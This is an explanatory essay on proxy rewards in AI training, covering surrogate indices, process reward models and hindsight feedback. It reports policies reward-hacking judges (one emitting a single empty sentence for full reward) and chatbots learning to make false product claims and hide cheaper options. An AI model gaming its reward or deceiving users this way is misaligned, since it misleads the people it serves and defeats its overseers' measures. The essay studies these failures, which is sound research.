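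The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job training programme that already had nine years of results. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and predicted them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With only six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, they came close to the programme's real long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

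Here the treatment is confident rewriting and the surrogate is tone. A developer takes 2,000 new plans like those in the archive and rewrites a random half. The untouched plans score 0.50 on average. The rewritten ones all sound confident, so they all score 0.67. The index estimate is therefore 17 extra successes per hundred rewritten plans, but the true effect is zero.

The surrogacy condition has failed. Among plans that sound confident, 67% of the untouched ones succeed but only 50% of the rewritten ones do, so the same tone implies a different chance of success in each group. Training a policy against the judge has the same effect as rewriting if the policy learns only the tone. When the developer has only the trained policy's plans and no untouched group, the failure appears as a breach of comparability, because confident plans succeeded 67% of the time in the archive and now succeed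 50% of the time.

Surrogacy can fail in two common ways. First, a treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate, which *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes as common in practice. Smaller classes, for example, may raise later earnings through skills that tests don't measure. Second, something unrecorded may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. In the archive, the planner's ability produced both the sound plan and the confident prose. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a hidden cause can distort the estimate even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

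The developer can't detect the failure by studying the archive and the new scores more carefully. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy has no testable implications in their set-up, because neither data set contains the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome together. The developer is in the same position, with results for the old plans but only scores for the new ones. Detecting the failure would require results for the new plans, which take a year to arrive.

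Athey and colleagues recommend that researchers build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of employment data predicted the long-term effects of many job training programmes, they will probably do so for the next one. This assumes that the next programme resembles the earlier ones. Nobody designed the Riverside programme to raise a surrogate index, but training an AI policy against such an index selects for whatever raises it most easily.

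The surrogate here needs to be an early result, such as people's employment in the first six quarters after they joined the programme. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses surrogates of the same kind to decide which customers should get price discounts. It assumes that a discount affects long-term revenue through things the company can observe early, such as how much content customers consume. Absence figures for the sixth week of a school plan would also qualify, but tone would not, because it is already in the document before anybody acts on it.

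### When the proxy rises and the outcome falls

Confident rewriting in the example is harmless, but a surrogate can also improve while the outcome gets worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) recounts the standard case, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug was approved because it reduced them. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but harms the outcome itself.

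Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three situations that can produce it, and each has a counterpart in the school plans:

- The treatment harms the outcome directly, by more than it helps through the surrogate. To sound assured, a policy might delete the warning that the bus contract ends in March.
- A hidden cause links the surrogate and the outcome, as the planner's ability does in the archive.
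- The treatment improves the surrogate in some cases and the outcome in others. Training might improve the tone of most plans and the substance of a few.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a marker can correlate strongly with survival even though a drug's effect on the marker doesn't predict its effect on survival. For example, patients may gain nothing if the risk of fatal side effects grows in proportion to the benefit the marker records. Surrogacy also describes a population, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs a case in which surrogacy holds but the paradox still occurs for individuals. This matters because training uses the scores of single plans, not the average effect that the surrogate index was designed to estimate.

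### How final answers become labels for steps

Researchers can test this quickly in competition maths, where they can train a policy on a judge's scores and track the real results during training. Much of the evidence concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

Labels for steps used to come from people. For the data set PRM800K, annotators marked individual steps of maths solutions as right or wrong. Math-Shepherd, a method by Wang and colleagues, derives the labels from final answers instead:

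1. Cut a solution off after some step.
2. Have a language model complete it several times from that point.
3. Check the final answers.
4. Label the step with the share of completions that were correct, or simply with 1 if any of them was.

If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the step gets 0.75 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels from the text, so it is a value model in the sense used so far, trained entirely on results.

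These labels measure how likely a step is to lead to a right answer, which may differ from whether the step is valid. Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step doesn't always make a right answer more likely. A flawed step, meanwhile, gets a good label if the model completing the solution fixes the mistake. If successful solutions also tend to have tidy transitions and an assured "therefore", those features predict the label, just as tone predicted success in the archive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a process reward model which favours plausible steps over valid ones can teach a policy to sound right while it becomes less reliable.

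### Reward Under Attack

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two open process reward models for this weakness, first on fixed texts and then by training a policy against them. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the probability of success at each step, and the researchers used its last step score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score. According to Liu and colleagues, its labels came from cases where completions and a language model judge agreed.

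For the fixed texts, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o alter thousands of worked solutions or the questions that went with them. GPT-4o also checked that each alteration did what it should, and the researchers inspected pairs whose score moved by more than 0.5. Some alterations changed only the wording, and others made the solution wrong or irrelevant. The average changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

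| Alteration | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, as it should with a good judge. Errors lowered scores much less consistently. Skywork's scores fell by only 0.15 on average when the solution contained an invented assumption. The paper describes Skywork as reliably catching swapped questions, but an average fall of 0.20 on those questions doesn't fit that description.

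After the wording tests, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. Against the 1.5B version of Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. This is overoptimization, in which training against a judge keeps raising its score while real results stall or fall. From the wording tests alone, a developer might have concluded that style affected neither model's scores.

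To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 examination, then had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. The mean reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the trained policy's after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57% the content component, but accuracy changed little during training, so the label doesn't mean that the mathematics improved. Rewording a solution leaves its length, layout and number of steps mostly unchanged, and the policy may have learned to imitate those too. The paper describes Skywork as encouraging elaborate but flawed reasoning. The 43% could also be somewhat too high, because rewording might lower a score for reasons unrelated to what training taught.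 Reworded solutions from the untrained policy would have measured this effect, but the comparison doesn't include any. The average fall of 0.02 in the fixed-text test suggests that the effect is small, though that test used the larger Skywork model.

When a policy was trained against Qwen, its reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes. Scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step made the problem worse, because adding a step can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so the safest response is one that doesn't attempt a solution.

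That exploit has little to do with confident style, and it complicates the paper's conclusion that current process reward models are fluency detectors. Qwen's scores fell by an average of 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, so it does respond to substance, but it had no way to penalise a solution for making no progress.

The result also raises doubts about PURE, a proposed remedy by Cheng and colleagues that both surveys discuss. PURE uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, on the view that summing encourages reward hacking. However, Liu and colleagues report that PURE also mixes in a small share of checkable rewards. Tiwari and colleagues used none, and a check of the final answer would have given the empty sentence no reward.

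### Why the fixed tests missed it

GPT-4o's rewordings turned one competent piece of writing into another. Training produces texts that nobody would put in a benchmark and reinforces those that score well, so a judge whose scores hold steady under ordinary rewording can still overrate some unusual way of writing. A separate search for adversarial tokens, guided by the reward model's gradients, found strings that sharply raised the small Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions. The search had little effect on the larger Skywork model and failed against Qwen.

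Better accuracy on fixed texts didn't protect the judge either. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, Zheng and colleagues list average scores of 73.5 for Qwen and 36.4 for the 1.5B Skywork model. Despite Qwen's higher score, the policy got the maximum reward from it with an empty sentence. Liu and colleagues report only a moderate correlation, about 0.52, between ProcessBench results and how well a model picks the best of several finished solutions. In their comparison, Skywork's 7B model had middling ProcessBench scores but came first in four of six tests of selection and search.

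The training experiment has clear limits. The policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, could initially solve almost none of the problems, so training had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce, and imitation was the easiest way to a higher score. A stronger policy might have gained real skill along with the style. The experiment also used few training problems and only two reward models, which differed in size, training target and scoring rule at once. For Skywork, the researchers ran the fixed tests on the 7B model and the training on the 1.5B one, so the comparison between tests and training is less direct than for Qwen. Still, the experiment shows that a judge's scores can barely respond to wording on fixed texts and yet stop tracking real results under training. For Skywork, wording accounted for a large part of the inflated score.

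A more recent experiment found a milder version in agents that edit video. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), the policy received a real outcome reward and a process reward for good habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on progress. When the weight on the process reward was fixed, that reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined after the 30th update, even though the policy was trained on both. The researchers suggest that the policy overused the rewarded habits and ran out of turns to finish the job. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 avoided most of the harm, but the average score on three types of task was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

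### Scoring the whole answer or each step

The obvious response is to drop step scores and judge only the finished work. Zheng and colleagues rate outcome reward models, which score complete answers, as more resistant to hacking than process reward models and hand-written rules, mainly because outcome models rely on verification against the truth. Their measurement is the standard deviation of text length in PRM800K, which is 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. They infer that step scores are noisier and easier to inflate with padding. But variation in length is very weak evidence of how easily a policy can fool a model, and the survey reports no training run that compares outcome and process models under equal pressure.

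*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, lists outcome models as easier to hack. It also presents process reward models as an application of potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. But that guarantee doesn't cover rewarding each step with its full score. Liu and colleagues describe a method closer to shaping, which Gao and colleagues introduced to curb reward hacking. It bases rewards on the differences between neighbouring steps' scores.

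Some of the disagreement arises because authors have different uses for reward models in mind. When Lightman and colleagues used them only to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, a process model gave 78.2% accuracy and an outcome model 72.4%. An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues found a smaller difference in final answers, with error rates of 14.1% for the process model and 14.8% for the outcome model, though the process model reduced reasoning errors from 4.4% to 3.5%. Selection can still pick a solution that the reward model overrates, but it doesn't train the policy to produce more of them.

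The evidence favours checking the final answer during training. Liu and colleagues describe PAPO, whose developers found that optimizing process scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse in maths. PAPO uses the process model only to compare the reasoning of answers that are already correct. In programming, Posterior-GRPO similarly adds the process reward only when the code works, so under both methods a persuasive step can't raise the reward for a wrong answer.

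In these comparisons, "outcome" has two meanings. In maths it often means that a program has checked the answer, whereas an outcome reward model is a trained model that scores complete answers, possibly without access to the truth. Zheng and colleagues' argument for robustness applies to the program's check. For attendance plans, a rule like PAPO's would have no correct answers to compare for a year. A trained model that responds only to style and scores the finished plan once would still give the confident version 0.67 and the hesitant one 0.25.

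## People and language models asked to predict the outcome

A school district with no archive of old plans to fit a judge to could ask an experienced head teacher or a general-purpose language model how well a new plan is likely to work, and train the policy on the answer. Such a rating is called foresight feedback because the judge predicts the outcome before it is known. Nobody has fitted either judge to absence figures, so their knowledge of attendance comes from experience or pretraining, as do their impressions of how a good plan sounds.

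### Why the reward has to contain a forecast

A long-standing argument in AI safety research starts from an extreme case, a decision whose effects take 40 years to appear. No developer can wait through enough 40-year episodes to train on them, so the overseer, the person or system that supplies the reward, has to predict what the action will lead to and base the reward on how good they judge that would be. This limits what the agent can learn, because it gets no reward for merits of a plan that the overseer can't foresee.

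The overseer can score more accurately by letting the agent act and looking at the first consequences before scoring, as with the six weeks of absence figures. Comparing plans directly also helps. Suppose a head teacher separately guesses next year's absence rate under each of two similar plans. Each guess may be wrong by two percentage points, while the plans differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the difference between the guesses is mostly error. Comparing the plans directly removes the uncertainties they share, such as the severity of the flu season.

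A bias toward confident writing still affects a comparison between two plans when only one of them sounds confident. In one proposed scheme, two agents submit rival plans, a and a′. The first agent earns C(a, a′), the overseer's judgment of how much better a is than a′, and the second earns the negative of that. If the overseer favours a confident tone, each agent gains by adopting it, whatever the other does. Once both have adopted it, neither has an advantage, but neither has a reason to drop it, even if sounding confident meant leaving out a useful warning.

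Safety researchers disagree about whether to rely on forecasts when real results are available. Critics object that forecasting leaves the overseer with the hardest part of the work. A program learning the board game Go needs only a reward for winning, from which it can learn which moves lead to a win. An overseer who scored every move before the game ended would have to understand Go at least as well as the program.

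Defenders reply that somebody has to make the prediction when the result is a century away, and they would rather trust the overseer than the agent. They also think people are better at approving actions than at specifying rewards. For example, a boat-racing program learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, which anyone watching would have disapproved of. They argue that a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas an overseer who approves each step would have to misjudge many steps in a row to allow such a plan.

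The critics answer that a good enough forecast brings back the incentives it was supposed to remove. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. An agent that plans ahead to collect R then has the same best actions as one that simply takes the most approved action each time. So an overseer who approves whatever leads to good long-term results is encouraging the same behaviour as a reward for those results, including any manipulation that would raise the score. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time for an overseer who predicts how well the finished book will sell. To predict accurately, the overseer has to imagine the later chapters, and if those contain propaganda, imagining them in detail may be enough to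 be influenced by it.

That example needs an overseer who can reconstruct a long manipulative text in advance, which seems unlikely. Confident style can sway an overseer without this, because the persuasive sentence is already in the text being scored. So even if the defenders are right that approval rarely leads to disaster, training on approval would still teach the policy to sound assured. Two later training methods build on the opposing positions. MONA rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast, while RLHS shows raters a simulated outcome before they score.

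### Ordinary ratings already contain forecasts

Developers who train on human ratings have usually assumed that people judge only what they see. On that assumption, a person comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour would prefer the one with the higher partial return, the sum of rewards within the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape reduces the reward, but most people would prefer the second.

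Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

V\*(start) − [rewards during the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the return an ideal agent could still expect from that situation. The term V\*(end) is a forecast, and the person has to supply it.

To test this, the researchers taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move deducted a small amount that depended on the road. The participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

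Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. Its average error on held-out data was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the partial return model. The difference is modest, but a second test also favored regret. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the agent's prospects more.

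The participants knew the rules and had practised, so they had a fair idea of what would happen next. Someone who rates an attendance plan has much less information to base a prediction on. No absences have happened yet, so the rewards during the "clip" are zero and the rating depends entirely on the forecast.

One advantage of forecasts over single results is that they can discount luck. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble that pays either 11 or −10 with equal chance, alongside a safe option worth 0. The gamble is worth taking because it earns 0.5 on average, but it wouldn't be if the prize fell to 9. Someone who ranks only the results will put a win above the safe option and a loss below it in both cases, so the ranking doesn't show which choice was better. A rater who judges the decision itself can identify the better choice. Similarly, a head teacher may recognise that an attendance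 plan was sound even though it coincided with a bad flu season.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out that if people's preferences follow regret, a reward model learns an approximation of the advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. Developers then mistake this for a reward. The researchers argue that ChatGPT and several other language models were trained this way. If the approximation were exact, the mistake would leave the best policy unchanged and speed up learning, because each score would already include the action's long-term effects. Errors in the approximation could bias the learned policy toward ending a task early or avoiding the end altogether.

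The older paper *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) deliberately uses human feedback as an advantage, on the idea that people's feedback reflects how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Its algorithm, COACH, updates the policy with the person's feedback instead of the critic's temporal-difference error that other methods use. No real outcome enters the update, so any excess credit the trainer gives a confident sentence reaches the policy in full.

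Raters' mistaken beliefs about the world also distort the learned reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) analyses a person who wants the right things but misunderstands how the environment works. A learning method that assumes the person understands it correctly will infer the wrong reward from their choices. In one example, an agent at the left end of a row of cells is penalised if it tries to move left, and it stays where it is. The reward learned from the mistaken person's choices is nevertheless high for that move. This happens even with unlimited data.

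People value some things for their own sake and others because they expect them to lead to something else, and learned rewards often mix the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture produces a policy that does badly by the person's real goals. A confident tone can enter the reward this way when a head teacher approves of it only as a sign of a capable planner.

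### Confident advisers and the cost of checking

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to evaluate two hypothetical financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than his accuracy justified, yet people tended to prefer him to the more moderate adviser and to think he knew more. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that confidence is a sign of knowledge.

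Trusting confident people is reasonable when they usually do know more, and people can stop doing it when they see it fail. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged witnesses who differed in confidence. They found confident witnesses more credible at first. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about something, the error lowered their credibility more if they had been sure of it, and a hesitant witness could end up more credible than a confident one.

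Feedback on accuracy can correct the bias toward confident advisers, but only if people get that feedback. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied whether people could see how accurate their advisers had been. When people could see this, they gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. When the information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's track record the more confident the adviser was, which made them less likely to discover that a confident adviser was inaccurate.

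Delayed outcomes create the same conditions as the second experiment. A district that wants an adviser's track record on attendance plans has to wait a year for each entry, and a short record is weak evidence. Suppose an adviser claims to be right 90% of the time but is really right 70% of the time. There is still a 15% chance that at least nine of his first ten plans will work, which would be at least as good as he claimed.

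These experiments mostly concern how sure an adviser sounds, while a policy can also gain from fluent prose and tidy structure. The participants weren't professional raters. But a policy has a stronger incentive to sound persuasive than ordinary advisers do, because training generates many versions of the same advice and reinforces the ones people rate highest.

### Ratings before and after the results

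Two studies tracked both early judgments and later results, and in each the judgments predicted the results poorly. A small bias toward confidence would matter less if early judgments were good predictors.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exams, and requires later courses that build on the first ones. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better student evaluations, but students of the better-evaluated professors tended to do worse in the follow-on courses. Less experienced professors tended to raise grades in the introductory course, while more experienced ones improved later performance more. A policy trained on the evaluations would have learned to teach in a way that left students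 worse prepared for later courses.

However, the students were rating a course they had just taken, not forecasting their later grades, and they could reasonably be pleased with a better exam result. The study shows that satisfaction can be inversely related to later results, but not that people who try to predict those results will fail.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closer to testing this. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas about prompting language models, including how effective each proposed method was likely to be. Some ideas came from human researchers and some from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each; 24 of the ideas came from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers chose a topic, received a random idea on it without knowing who had written it, and spent an average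 of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the data set but not the method itself. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished papers and code, also without knowing each idea's source.

The average scores, from 1 to 10, were as follows:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
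| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. The larger drop doesn't seem to come from worse execution, since reviewers scored the two groups almost the same for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

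For training, it also matters whether the early scores could identify the better ideas within each group. The correlation between predicted and later effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to do worse. These figures are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the early scores may contain some useful information. But a developer who had rewarded predicted effectiveness would have favoured the AI ideas by 1.2 points, and after the experiments those ideas scored 0.7 points lower than the human ones.

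Polished prose is probably not the main explanation, because the earlier study had used a language model to put all the ideas into a common writing style before the experts rated them. The reviewers seem to have responded to the ideas' promise, since many of their comments gave a method credit on the assumption that it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." After the experiments, almost all of the reviewers discussed the actual performance, and many found weaknesses that nobody had mentioned before, such as missing comparisons with existing methods.

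The agent also tended to promise large studies with experts or native speakers, which took little effort to propose and which reviewers found exciting. In six of the 24 AI projects, the researchers replaced such a study with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six projects barely changed the results, so unrealistic studies explain little of the overall drop. Still, they show that a plan's content can persuade a judge, not only its tone. Rewriting every plan in neutral language would therefore not remove the influence of impressive studies that nobody will run.

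The second set of scores still consists of reviewers' opinions rather than pure outcomes, though the reviewers could see experimental results and rated effectiveness by comparing the method with established ones. At the study's rates of pay, the 43 results cost about $120,000 in fees, before computing costs. Si and colleagues suggest training models on past experimental results to predict new ones, which would make the forecaster a judge trained on outcomes.

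### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of plans in an hour, so developers often use one where they can't afford experts. Persuasive writing can still sway its ratings, even though it has no reputation to protect and no liking for the author.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added persuasive phrases to incorrect maths solutions, such as flattery, appeals to authority and claims that most people agree. Language model judges scored the solutions up to 8% higher on average, even though the phrases didn't correct any mistakes. Combining several persuasion techniques increased the effect, and larger models weren't much more resistant.

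In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues added phrases that signalled confidence or doubt to answers without changing the answers' claims. All the judges they tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark answers down for such phrases, especially those that signalled doubt. This suggests that a policy trained against these judges would gain more by removing its caveats than by saying it is certain, even though the caveats may be the most useful part of an attendance plan for its reader.

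Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer judges may resist these phrases. But the judges in the maths experiment could have found the mistakes by working through the solutions, while a judge of attendance plans has no such check. General ability doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Before Turtel and colleagues trained their news forecaster on real results, it did barely better than answering 50% every time.

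The more recent *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise good research plans when nobody is trying to fool them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers rated them. Four researchers rated each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and the model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

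Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, with 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's best result is only just distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would score 77%.

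Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with research quality. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite being instructed not to. Accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points when the question was removed, though there were only 18 such pairs. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by repeatedly tying its proposal back to the question, whether or not the research was worth doing.

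The experts had trouble too. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. This figure compares researchers from different discussion pairs, so the increase can't simply come from two people persuading each other. But only a minority of judgments were that confident, so a developer who trained a policy on single ratings of every proposal would mostly be using the kind of judgment experts don't agree on.

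The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that this is too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models also had few tokens to think with and no web search. More time might raise both scores. It might also reduce the influence of presentation, since a flawed experimental design takes longer to notice than tone does.

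The labels in TASTE are expert preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with the same limitation. It reconstructed 1,099 machine learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with reviewers' soundness scores. *TastyBench* instead tests whether models can predict something that happens later, namely how quickly papers gather citations. Frontier models also did badly at this, though citations may be a flawed measure of research quality, according to the project's report.

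A model that got every pair in TASTE right would therefore have learned to predict which proposals experts prefer. In the study by Si and colleagues, expert ratings of untested ideas had almost no measurable relation to how effective the ideas turned out to be. If that also holds for safety research, a perfect score on TASTE would be weak evidence that the model can forecast results.

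## Judging with hindsight, and the case against it

If judges predict results badly, a developer could show them the result before they rate, or a simulated one when the real result is a year away. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *RLHS* as reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite, basing the reward on an overseer's forecast, because an AI rewarded for results can learn to bring them about in ways nobody intended.

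### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues consider a user who talks to an AI and then acts on its advice. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends and z the user's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the utility the user can expect from then on, which depends on z because z determines what the user does next. The two values average this utility over different beliefs about s:

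foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the user's own beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over a world model's beliefs, P(s | w)

A world model predicts the current state of the world and what will happen next, using the information w. The user's beliefs depend on z, and therefore on what the AI told them. This means an AI can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. But the AI can't change w if the world model never receives the conversation.

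Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. Buying a set without 8K counts as −1, buying the cheapest set with 8K as 1, and buying nothing as 0. An honest chatbot tells the customer that nothing fits, so the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest set has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure this is true and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so a customer who rates the chatbot on the spot will prefer the dishonest one. A world model that looks up the set's real features gives a hindsight value of −1.

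The problem extends beyond shopping because ratings of unfinished work usually contain a forecast, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues.

### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues simulated the customers as well as the outcomes. Each comparison ran as follows:

1. A simulated customer with one fixed requirement talks to the chatbots of two online stores. The chatbots have a table of product features that the customer can't see.
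2. In each store the customer picks one of three products or buys nothing.
3. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer decides which store gave the better service.

Leaving out step 3 gives ordinary training on immediate feedback. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 11,000 comparisons per task, with 1,000 of those set aside for validation. Llama-3.1-70B served as both customer and world model in the main runs. They measured true utility on the scale of the television example, except that when a customer overpays for a suitable product, the utility is the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

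Under partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the product they bought. Under full hindsight, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, the customer gets all the outcome information. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
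|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Partial hindsight turned the decline in utility into a gain, and full hindsight further narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility. Even so, a utility of 0.18 isn't far above the zero that a shop would score by selling nothing. Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, possibly because PPO keeps generating new answers and raising their scores, while DPO learns from a fixed set.

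The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In both, immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility. The effects also spread beyond the training task. When the model was trained on shopping alone, its average score on a set of tests for made-up information went from 0.44 to 0.43 with immediate feedback and to 0.50 with hindsight.

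*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, measured how immediate feedback changed the chatbots' language. In the shopping task, unverified claims increased by 55.6%, misleading half-truths by 57.8% and empty rhetoric by 39.8%. On two more general sets of questions, every increase was below 10%. The chatbots therefore learned to change their presentation as well as to make false and misleading claims about the products.

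Liang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of training with 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios using versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. The regret rate is how often buyers wanted to return the product.

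| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People's first ratings didn't distinguish between the two chatbots, even though one left its customers worse off. For that chatbot, first ratings had no significant correlation with people's true utility. The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, with chatbot replies generated in advance, so it covered far less variety than the number of participants suggests. The participants also didn't spend their own money.

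Partial hindsight can't expose a mistake about a product the customer never took home. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only match. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, since it did have adjustable racks. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, on the researchers' measure, but the outcome didn't reflect the missing 0.19. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

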